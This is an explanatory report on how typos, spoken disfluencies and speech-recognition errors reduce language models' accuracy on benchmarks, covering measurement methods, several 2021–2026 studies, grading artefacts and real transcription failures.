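# How typos, disfluent speech and transcription errors affect the reasoning and judgment of language models

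## What noisy input is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most tests of these models use clean questions, such as printed exam problems, but real users hit the wrong key, say "um", change their minds halfway through a sentence, or use software that transcribes their speech incorrectly. Researchers call the resulting text noisy input, where "noise" means anything in the text that differs from what the person meant to send. Human readers can usually tell what was meant. Language models often can too, but noise sometimes leads them to change their advice or to get a question wrong that they answer correctly in its clean version.

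### Three routes from a person to the model

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* by Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) uses a school math problem as its running example. Miguel "uses 2 pads of paper a week", each pad has 30 sheets, and the question is "how many sheets does he use every month?" Assuming four weeks in a month, the answer is 240.

Someone typing fast might hit the key next to the right one and send "2 pads of paoer a week". They might also swap two letters, typing "sehets" for "sheets", or leave out a space, typing "aweek". The rest of the message is unchanged.

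When someone says the problem aloud and software transcribes every word, the resulting text begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper" and ends "how many sheets does he use in a, uh, month?", with a "you know" and a "right" in between. The numbers are now words instead of digits, and the two sentences have become one long one. Hu and colleagues converted six test sets this way, and the average question grew from 41 words to 69 and from about two commas to eighteen.

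On the third route, a dictation tool such as Typeless uses another language model to clean or shorten the transcript before it reaches the main model. This produces a dictation rewrite. A light rewrite drops the fillers and keeps the order. A heavy one puts the question before the facts, as in "How many sheets does Miguel use in a month if he uses 2 pads ..." This is grammatical, but it is no longer what the person said. A model acting as judge found that only 73% of the heavy rewrites had the same meaning as the original question, compared with 89% of the conversational versions.

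A language model wrote the spoken versions in this experiment, imitating podcast talk. They have the "um"s and loose grammar of speech but no mishearings, because no real speech was transcribed.

Whether speakers see the text before it is sent depends on the product. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* describes dictation as speech that becomes editable text in the message box, although on a phone, releasing the microphone button sends it. Voice mode is a spoken conversation. In a system called a cascade, speech recognition produces text and a separate language model answers it. A speech model takes the audio directly, without a separate transcript.

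### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words from a fixed list. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), models use pieces because new words keep appearing however large a collection of text grows, so a list of whole words would always have gaps. Pieces can be combined to form words that weren't in the model's training data.

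A common word is often a single token, and a typo can split it into several. The blog post *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* points out that in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, "happy" is one token while "hapyp" is two, "hap" and "yp". A person can correct the typo by swapping the last two letters, but rearranging those two tokens can't produce "happy". The model has to work out the intended word from context or from having been trained on the same misspelling.

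Fillers add tokens next to the original ones, whereas typos replace some of the originals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, counted tokens in 500 school maths problems. Adding fillers lengthened the problems from 59 tokens to 63, and the overlap with the clean version stayed at 99%. Mistyping one word in ten gave a similar length, 62 tokens, but an overlap of 92%.

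A transcription error may produce only ordinary tokens and correctly spelled words, as when the software writes "a weak" for "a week", so the mistake can't be detected from the spelling.

### Speech recognition and word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Its standard score is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* explain, one lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

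WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a person says "Miguel uses two pads of paper a week" and the software writes "Miguel he uses two pads of paper weak". It has inserted "he", deleted "a" and substituted "weak" for "week". Three errors over eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5%. The rate can pass 100% because insertions count. If a person says "yes" and the software writes "yes it is", the rate is 200%. Around 2023 and 2024, good systems had error rates of about 1.4% on audiobook recordings, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

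WER is a rough guide to how a language model will interpret a transcript. It weights every word equally, so dropping "a" counts as much as transcribing "thirty" as "thirteen", though only the second error changes Miguel's answer. Scorers also commonly remove or standardise "um" and "uh" before counting errors, so two transcripts can have the same WER when one is full of fillers and the other has none.

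### Kinds of disfluency

A disfluency is a break in the flow of speech, such as a filler or a broken-off word. Jurafsky and Martin give an utterance that contains both, and *Disfl-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates three more kinds with a single question about Easter.

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Adds a sound or phrase without content | "I do uh" |
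| Fragment | Breaks off a word | "main- mainly business data processing" |
| Repetition | Says the same thing again | "When is Eas ugh Easter this year?" |
| Self-correction | Replaces one word with another | "When is Lent I meant Easter this year?" |
| False start | Drops one sentence and begins a different one | "How much no wait when is Easter this year?" |

Self-corrections and false starts leave the abandoned words in the transcript. If a speaker says "Lent" and corrects it to "Easter", both words remain, and the model has to work out which to ignore. The reason for the correction also seems to matter. In *Disfluent Cues for Enhanced Speech Understanding in Large Language Models*, Rohanian, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023) sorted corrections by motive. Models did clearly worse when the speaker had changed their mind about what to ask or was fixing a wrong word, but about as well as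 on fluent questions when the speaker was only making the wording more exact, as in "schools or... rather public schools".

The term "disfluency" remains in common use, though Language Log's *Spontaneities* objects that normal, fluent, spontaneous speech is full of so-called disfluencies. It proposes calling them "spontaneities" instead.

Speech still has a looser sentence structure than writing after the fillers are removed. Without the "um"s, Miguel's problem begins "so, if Miguel, uses two pads of paper, every week" and runs on as one chain of clauses. Experiments can vary this structure, called spoken phrasing, separately from the fillers.

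### Scoring the same question twice

Some questions are harder than others, so comparing one set of clean questions with a different set of noisy ones would confuse noise with difficulty. In a paired comparison, researchers give the model the same item in a clean and a noisy version and score both. Hu and colleagues write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then average the difference over all N items:

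Change in accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (noisy score − clean score)

The comparison works only if both versions of a question have the same right answer. Hu and colleagues therefore keep typos out of numerals. Zhu and colleagues allow typos in numerals, so swapping two digits can turn 14 into 41 and change the problem. Some of the answers they count as errors may therefore be correct for the altered question.

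Papers report changes in accuracy either in percentage points or as relative changes, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 50% to 45% is 5 percentage points, but a relative fall of 10%, since the model has lost a tenth of its right answers. Hu and colleagues report an average relative fall of 9.7% for their spoken and rewritten versions, which is equivalent to 6.2 percentage points in their results.

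The change in average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers flipped in each direction, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 clean problems right and 130 of the noisy versions, a fall of 5 points. The noise may have made ten right answers wrong and corrected none, or it may have made 25 wrong and corrected 15. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired data, uses only the flipped items to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The probability is about 1 in 500 for ten against none but more than 1 in 10 for 25 against 15, so in the second case the 5-point fall would be weak evidence of any harm.

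Some answers flip even when the input has no noise. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean items twice, 7.5% of the answers (15 in every 200) changed because of small numerical differences in how the computer processes questions in batches.

The GPT-3.5 post is an example of one-sided counting. Its author discarded every question that the model had missed in clean form, so the clean score was 100% by construction and typos could only lower it. The resulting 88.8% doesn't count answers that a typo might have put right. When the author had the model correct the spelling before answering, the score rose to 92.0%. This comparison showed flips in both directions, because the correction fixed some answers and spoiled others, probably when the model guessed the wrong word.

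### Two explanations

Suppose a model wrongly answers 120 to the spoken version of Miguel's problem. The misreading explanation is that it lost track of the question somewhere in the long chain and took 30 sheets as the whole week's use. A pharmacist makes the same kind of mistake by reading a scrawled "15 mg" as "50 mg" and then carefully filling the prescription for the wrong dose.

The model may also have understood the request but answered it differently because of how it looked. A consultant might do the same, sending a page of reasoning in reply to a carefully written email but two lines in reply to the same question typed hastily on a phone, even if the typos left it perfectly clear. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and if careless questions in that writing tended to get careless replies, a model could have picked up the pattern. On this learned-shift explanation,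 the model might work out correctly that Miguel uses 60 sheets a week, and stop there. The shift need not be towards less effort, but people usually assume it is. "Effort" means how much work goes into an answer, and researchers can measure it only imperfectly, by counting reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working towards an answer), steps or the length of the reply.

Accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations, since 120 and 60 both score zero, but the remedies differ. If the model misreads the request, it makes sense to improve the speech recognition or have the model repeat the request back before it acts. Repeating the request does little if the model understood it the first time. In that case, the remedy is to change the training or the instructions so that a sloppy-looking request gets the same work as a tidy one. Cleaning up the text could help under either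 explanation, because it may restore lost words or only remove the careless look, so a successful clean-up does not reveal the cause. Both explanations could also be true, for different questions or different models. Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both favor misreading as the explanation.

### Work before 2025

Research on noisy text is older than today's chatbots. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation programs on misspelt text. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, one leading German-to-English system fell from 34.2 to 10.7 with misspellings that real people had made, and to 3.4 with two letters swapped in every word of four letters or more. A German speaker translated a similarly scrambled sentence without trouble. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural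 Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that adding artificial misspellings to the training data recovered between 20% and 50% of the score lost to natural ones. To test disfluent questions, Gupta and colleagues created Disfl-QA by having people write self-corrections and false starts into nearly 12,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Google's T5 model answered "France" when asked which country Normandy is in, but "Denmark" when the question began with "Norse" and then corrected itself to "Normandy". Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 89.6 to 61.6 on the disfluent questions, mostly because it began to treat answerable questions as unanswerable. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, tested step-by-step reasoning with a program that searches common typos for the most damaging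 ones. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, one such typo lowered the small model Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Random typos lowered it only to 39.2%, compared with 27.1% for four chosen by the program. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, fell from 88% to 81% with eight typos chosen for their effect on Mistral-7B.

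## How large the loss is, and the case that much of it is small or an artefact

In August 2026, Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues separately measured how much ordinary typos and fillers reduce the performance of current models. Both tested small open models on GSM8K's school maths problems and imitated the same two slips, hitting a neighbouring key and swapping two letters. Hu and colleagues found average losses of 4.2 and 1.9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found losses of 7.5 to 27.8 points, depending on the model and the slip. Much of the difference seems to come from how each group made its noisy questions.

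### Two measurements

Hu and colleagues' program, HIVE, alters a written question in seventeen ways, eleven of which imitate speech or dictation and six typing. They applied it to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Of the six tests they used, GSM8K and two rebuilt versions of it, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k, cover school maths, and HumanEval covers programming. The other two are multiple choice. From MMLU-Pro they took science and maths questions with ten options each, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Each model answered 200 questions per test, or all 164 for HumanEval, and the researchers repeated everything with five random seeds. Each change in the table is in percentage points and averages 25 runs.

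| | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM1k | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.8% | 67.9% | 65.1% | 69.9% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| Conversational phrasing | −5.7 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −6.2 | −1.6 | −4.1 |
| Prepared-talk phrasing | −2.6 | −5.4 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Fillers added to the written question | −3.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Neighbouring key | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.7 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −4.1 |
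| Two letters swapped | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −2.8 |

The paper's headline figures look larger because they are relative changes, averaged over all six tests: 7.4% for conversational phrasing, 4.1% for prepared talk, 4.4% for added fillers and 5.0% for neighbouring-key typos. The averages also hide some large losses, such as the 20.3 points Qwen3-8B lost on HumanEval when the programming task was phrased conversationally.

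Fillers are only part of the reason conversational phrasing lowers accuracy. Adding about nine of them to a written question lowered accuracy, but deleting them from the conversational version, which left its run-on sentence structure, did not raise it. On GSM8K, the conversational version lost 5.7 points with the fillers and 6.2 without them. Some other features of transcribed speech did little harm on the same test. Writing numbers as words lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and removing all capitals and punctuation lowered it by 2.2.

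Hu and colleagues conclude that speaking lowers scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing does on maths and code, but no more than typing does on multiple choice, where the gap was 0.3 points on one test and zero on the other. However, their average for speech includes the heavy dictation rewrite, which alone lowered scores on GSM8K by 26.3 points. Without it, the GSM8K gap shrinks from 6.6 points to about 3. Both kinds of noise still lowered scores on multiple choice. On TruthfulQA, conversational phrasing and neighbouring-key errors each lowered them by 4.1 points. The losses on MMLU-Pro were smaller, but the models got only a third of those questions right to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

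Zhu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four tests, with three seeds. In their main experiment they altered one letter in 10% of the words, or inserted fillers at the same rate. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though on only 100 questions per test and without fillers. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
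|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97% | 93% | 82% | – |

The other three tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). GPT-5.4's average score across all four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. The score fell further when the model's reasoning mode was on.

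More typos caused larger losses in accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 76.0% when 5% of the words had neighbouring-key errors, and to 19.1% when 30% did.

### Why the results disagree

Only HIVE keeps numerals free of typos. To test how much a damaged numeral matters, Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 10% of the words in GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved in clean form. When a swap hit a numeral, 77% of the right answers became wrong, compared with 33% when none did. Once they took into account whether a numeral was hit, the share of damaged tokens no longer predicted which answers would fail.

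Some of those failures may be correct answers to a problem changed by a mistyped number. A person reading the same message would also get it wrong, unless something else in the problem revealed the typo. These failures still matter to whoever mistyped the number, but they are weak evidence of how well a model reads misspelt text.

Errors in numerals can't be the whole explanation, though. A third of the right answers were lost even when the numerals were intact, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' net loss of 1.9 points for swapped letters. PIQA questions rarely depend on a number, yet neighbouring-key errors still lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on them from 89.2% to 72.5%.

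A third study, which also leaves numbers unchanged, got results closer to those of Hu and colleagues. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, bases its typos on each language's keyboard layout. It mistypes long words more often than short ones, makes more errors towards the end of a word, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. With typos in 10% of the words, the models trained to follow instructions had relative losses in score of between 3.7% (the largest Gemma model) and 9.9% (the smallest Gemma model), averaged over languages and tasks. Larger Qwen models showed no such advantage over smaller ones.

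English was among the languages least affected by typos. Qwen models lost 5.6% in English, compared with 17.5% in Bengali. In English, OLMo models lost 3.0%, while Gemma models scored 2.0% higher with typos than without. Studies that test only English may therefore understate the loss for many users.

Realistic typos also do less harm than random ones. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model maths problems in four languages. It scored 42.7% with human-like typos in 40% of the words, and 26.0% with typos that ignored the keyboard layout. They suggest this is because models' training data contains real people's typos. Hu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but of only about half a point.

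The disagreement over fillers is easier to explain. Zhu and colleagues put a few at natural pauses, which lengthened a problem by about 7%. HIVE inserts one every few words, wherever that falls, which adds 46% more tokens. The result can be a sentence few people would say, such as "how many sheets does I mean, he use every month?" Tripling the rate of fillers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment still left Qwen3.5-9B at 84.0%, so quantity may not be all that matters, and fillers that break up a phrase may do more harm than those between phrases.

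Even within Zhu and colleagues' paper, the loss for the same model on the same test varies widely. Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 18 points in the main experiment and by 5, 16 and 38 points in three smaller ones. Swapped letters lowered it by 27.8 points in the main experiment and by 1.2 in the smaller experiment with 500 problems. The experiments used different samples and prompts, but the range is too wide for any single figure from the paper to represent the effect of typos.

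According to *perturber* (2026), it is a general problem that research groups each write their own typo generator, because small differences between the generators make results hard to compare. The paper presents a shared software service that makes noisy test questions using 68 standard alterations, so that two groups testing "typos" could at least test the same ones.

### The case that there is little to worry about

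Hu and colleagues varied the share of words with a typing error from 6% to 100%, using two models and three tests. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply, by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K once every word was affected. The blog post *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* puts the human typo rate at about 3% and describes models as mostly robust in that range. If both figures are right, people typically make far fewer typos than it takes to lower accuracy, and the largest losses occur only in text that hardly anyone would send.

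Larger models can also cope with far stranger input. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models GSM8K problems with every character as a separate token, so that no word appeared in its usual form. Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. They then inserted an invisible character after every visible one. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, but Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% on the same text. The words were still spelt correctly, so this tests tolerance of unusual tokens more than of typos.

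Chance is another worry. The 7.5% flip rate between Hu and colleagues' two clean runs is larger than the net loss from conversational phrasing. Suppose these flips are random and equally likely in either direction. The difference between two runs of the same N questions then has a standard deviation of

√0.075 ÷ √N

which is about 1.9 percentage points for 200 questions and 2.7 for 100. If GPT-5.4 is similarly unstable, its fall from 97 right answers to 93 on GSM8K could easily be chance. Its fall to 82 with swapped letters could not.

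Chance would also help explain why some models seem to improve. *LANTERN* (2026), a set of tests with noisy questions, reports slightly higher scores with typos for some models on some tests. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, Phi-4's score dropped by 9.8% while two smaller models gained a little. Results on GPQA, a very hard science test, showed no clear pattern. If a model is mostly guessing, typos can do little to lower its score, and chance can move it up or down.

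Some of the measured loss may be an artefact, because adding noise can change a problem's meaning. Qwen2.5-7B wrote HIVE's spoken versions and also judged whether they had kept their meaning. It rejected 6% of the prepared-talk versions and about 10% of the conversational ones, but it may have passed too many of its own rewrites. Hu and colleagues read 20 GSM8K problems that it had passed and that Llama-3.1-8B got right only in clean form. In three of them, the rewrite had changed the meaning.

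The last objection is that automatic graders often require an answer in one particular form, so a change in the input can alter the score by changing how the answer is written. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with twelve wordings of the instructions. On a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when the researchers scored it by the probability it gave to each option. When another language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and human markers largely agreed with that judge. The study did not test typos, but a grader this sensitive to harmless rewording could be just as sensitive to spelling.

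### The Claude Haiku case

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* describes a grader going wrong in this way. The experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a programming test, and gave it to several of Anthropic's Claude models with their hidden reasoning switched off. As the typo rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for the smaller Haiku.

They first considered whether hard-to-read text made Haiku try harder, as awkward fonts are said to do for students. That should have made its answers longer, but Haiku and Opus both wrote less as the typos increased. They then tested other small models. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both improved with typos, while small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not. On two other tests, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, typos lowered Haiku's accuracy as usual. The benefit seemed to exist only for Haiku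 on this one test.

The experimenters found in the logs that Haiku often answered a single task with several separate blocks of code, and the grader marked only the last one. If the solution was in an earlier block, Haiku got no credit. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the grader was more likely to mark the solution. When the experimenters checked every block, the improvement with typos disappeared. Changing only the grader raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

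Typos changed how Haiku answered, but they didn't make it better at programming. The same grading fault could also produce a false loss, if noise led a model to put its answer somewhere the grader didn't check. Opus also tended to write several blocks, so its measured 9% fall may overstate or understate the real loss.

### What survives the objections

The argument from human typing rates is weaker than it looks, because the blog post's typo rates appear to count characters rather than words. In its 24-word sample passage, two words (about 8%) are misspelt at the 2% rate and three (12.5%) at the 4% rate. A rate of 3% would therefore mean a typo in roughly one word in ten, just below the point where accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Many people correct their typos before sending, so the text that reaches a model may be cleaner than this. But some people type much worse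 than average, and Zhao and colleagues found losses when 10% of words were altered and the numbers were left unchanged.

Typos also tend to cluster. Hu and colleagues found that putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as putting one error in each of 50%, presumably because a word with three wrong letters often can't be guessed. An average error rate doesn't show whether a word that the answer depends on has become unrecognizable.

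Random flips matter a great deal for a single small test and much less for an average over many runs. Hu and colleagues' main results cover 25 runs of 200 questions, or 5,000 comparisons. By the same formula, chance would typically move that average by about 0.4 points. The losses from conversational phrasing (5.7 points) and neighbouring-key typos (4.2 points) are far larger than that, but the 0.5-point loss from writing numbers as words is not. Because some answers flip by chance, not every changed answer can be counted as damage.

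Changes of meaning account for little of the loss from spoken phrasing. When Hu and colleagues kept only the questions that had passed the meaning check, the average relative loss fell from 7.4% to 7.0% for conversational phrasing and from 4.1% to 3.7% for prepared talk. The loss from the heavy dictation rewrite fell further, from 24.1% to 14.9%, which means that much of the apparent loss came from questions whose meaning had changed. The check missed three altered problems, so the remaining losses are probably still slightly too high.

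Grading doesn't seem to explain the GSM8K results either. Hu and colleagues read 20 failures by hand, and none came from an answer in the wrong format. That is a small sample from one model, and nobody has checked most of the other results this way.

Some of the loss may also be real but reflect memorisation rather than reasoning. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may have memorised some of its problems, and a typo might stop a model from recalling the answer. Hu and colleagues tested this with the two rebuilt versions. GSM-Symbolic keeps the structure of the original problems but changes the names and numbers, and GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style. Conversational phrasing lowered scores by 5.7 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on each of the other two, so memorisation can explain very little of that loss. It may explain more of the loss from neighbouring-key errors,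 which fell from 4.2 points on GSM8K to 2.7 on GSM1k, and from added fillers, which fell from 3.4 to 1.6.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models on a harder set of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. These problems are less likely to be in the models' training data, and accuracy still generally fell as the number of typos rose. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so the results are better evidence that typos lower accuracy than of how much they lower it.

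Larger commercial models lose accuracy too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on altered versions of six multiple-choice tests. In a sample they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed for an answer. Typos lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge. Across the six tests, three kinds of alteration (typos, deleted small words and extra spaces) lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points on average.

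The larger figures from Romanou and colleagues are worst cases. For each test, they took the change to the words that caused the largest loss. These losses averaged 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The open models in the study, with up to 70 billion parameters, lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points on the same measure. Choosing the worst of several results tends to exaggerate the loss, and because the researchers ran each condition only once, they could not separate the effect of noise in the prompt from random changes in the models' answers. The study's widely quoted maximum of about 21% matches the loss of a small Llama model when the researchers padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, and does not come from typos.

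The best-supported estimate is that typical typos and spoken phrasing lower scores on these tests by roughly 2 to 6 points, with much larger losses when errors are dense or affect a number. That estimate comes mostly from small open models. The strongest models in any of these studies are Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released newer ones.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well models handle real questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks present the facts in a sensible order with the irrelevant details removed. People without a lawyer often bury the important fact in a long story or leave it out. When Lou and Shin degraded the questions in a small sample from a law exam, all three models they tested did worse. Tests that only add typos to benchmark questions therefore leave out the disorganisation that may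 accompany typos in a real message, such as one from a tenant facing eviction.

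## What real speech and real transcription errors add

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues used recordings, so their "spoken" questions contain no real mishearings. Hu and colleagues point out that using a computer-generated voice would not have added many, because it speaks so clearly that a recogniser transcribes it almost exactly. Several studies that do use audio rely on such voices, so they probably understate the losses from transcription errors.

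### What recognition software gets wrong

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) found that substitutions, where the software writes a wrong word in place of the right one, made up about 60% of the errors in transcripts of young British men talking spontaneously. The software got most of the words right for most speakers, but every transcript contained some substantial errors. Errors in names, places, medical conditions and drug names are a particular worry because these words come up often in healthcare and policing.

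Speech recognisers also leave words out, sometimes by design. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), transcription is often meant to capture what the speaker intended to say, and it treats disfluencies as errors to remove. This helps a language model when the software removes filler such as "um", but not when it removes a word that changes the meaning, such as "not".

Sometimes the software writes words that nobody said. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers speech recognition in 19 African languages. In 14 of them, native speakers found transcripts in which Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, repeated the same text in a loop. It transcribed the start of one Soga recording correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. Such loops affected 1.2% of utterances with the smallest version of Whisper and 0.6% with a larger one. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal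 Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma model wrote Russian for 19.2% of the English recordings in one collection. A mention of Saint Petersburg in readings from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* triggered the switch.

Transcription errors also depend on the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "default", which was transcribed as "de fall" when said with a strong Marathi accent. A recogniser can work well for one person and badly for another, and a typo generator doesn't reproduce this difference because it treats all users alike.

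### An error that leaves no trace

A transcription error can be harder to notice than a loop or a page of Russian. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says "Heat down" to a smart-home system while other people are talking in the background, and Whisper writes "Feet down." The language model has to turn the request into a command with an action and an object, and it outputs "deactivate" and "feet" instead of "decrease" and "heat".

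If the person had typed "haet down", the misspelling would have signaled an error and the letters would have suggested "heat". "Feet" is spelled correctly, so the only clue is that it makes no sense in a request about a house. In another example, "is it going to rain on monday" became "Is it going straight on Monday?" and the model classified it as a question about transport. In a third, "Turn off the screen brightness" became "turn off this room privately", and the model switched off privacy mode, which the user had never mentioned.

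Most of the commands in this test are so simple that the fine-tuned model got all of them right when it received the correct text. Its errors with Whisper's transcripts therefore came from mistakes in the transcripts. With those transcripts, it got 98.3% of commands right when the researchers added no noise, 82.9% with moderate background talk, and 60.2% when the background talk was as loud as the speaker.

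### The same questions as text and as transcripts

Two more studies allow the same comparison. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) tested models on questions about written passages, and *VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on general knowledge. The table shows scores out of 100 on the same items, given as correct text and as transcripts of recordings with no added noise.

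| Study | What the score measures | Voices | Correct text | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Choi | Overlap with the right answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | Synthetic | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Right answers (GPT-4o) | Synthetic | 64.4 | 60.7 |
| Havare and colleagues | Right piece of code among the top five results | Synthetic | 92 | 87 |
| Choi and colleagues | Smart-home commands fully right | Human | 100 | 98.3 |
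| Choi and colleagues | Kind of request to a home assistant | Human | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Choi and colleagues | Details of the same requests | Human | 83.9 | 59.8 |

With synthetic voices, the losses are 0.6 to 5 points, about the same as those from typos and spoken phrasing. The last two rows come from 13,078 recordings of people making requests to a home assistant. The model usually still identified the type of request, but its score for details, such as a date or a type of music, fell by 24 points. Some of the wrong answers were partly right, and a score that gives partial credit fell by 16 points. Text-only imitations of speech usually leave these details intact.

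We can learn little from this evidence about misheard numbers, which could be the most harmful errors in a maths problem or a prescription. Jung and Choi removed every question that contained digits because they were unsure how the synthetic voice would read the digits.

Havare and colleagues found that speech recognisers handle specialised vocabulary badly. When they turned written questions about code into synthetic speech and transcribed it, "ASCII" became "ask key", "async" became "a sink", and the function name "realloc()" became "real lock open close parentheses". The software also tended to drop spoken symbols such as "not equal" or turn them into ordinary phrases. A programmer might work out "ask key" from the sound, but a search system that matches the question to code has only the written words.

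The same researchers tested Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Bengali, where word error rates ranged from about 35% to 73%. They measured the effect on code search only in English, so the loss for speakers of the other four languages is unknown, though it is probably larger than five points.

### Information that no model can restore

Jung and Choi's study is the most useful of these for finding where the loss comes from. They gave four language models 1,500 Korean questions, each with a written passage containing the answer. A synthetic voice read the questions aloud, and the researchers mixed in noise at seven levels before transcribing them with Whisper. The table shows five of the levels, given in decibels as the voice's strength relative to the noise. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the voice. The last column shows how much of its score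 on the correct text each model kept.

| Noise level | Characters wrong in the transcript | Share of score kept, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| +20 dB (faint noise) | 3.5% | 99% |
| +5 dB | 6.9% | 96–97% |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 93–94% |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 81–84% |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 63–71% |

The models scored from 66 to 87 on correct text, but they lost similar shares of their scores on the transcripts. This fits the explanation that the transcripts were missing crucial words, which a more able model can't recover. If enough clues had remained to work out the question, the better models should have used them and lost less. At the worst noise level, the model with the lowest score on correct text kept the largest share of its score.

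Liu and colleagues' figures show the same pattern in English. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini each kept 94% of their text score with Whisper's transcripts and 90% with those from an older recogniser.

This is good evidence that information is lost before the language model processes the input. It doesn't rule out other causes, because models that had all learned to give worse answers to garbled text could also show similar proportional losses. Jung and Choi didn't test whether people could understand the noisiest recordings, and at −10 dB a human listener might have missed many of the same words.

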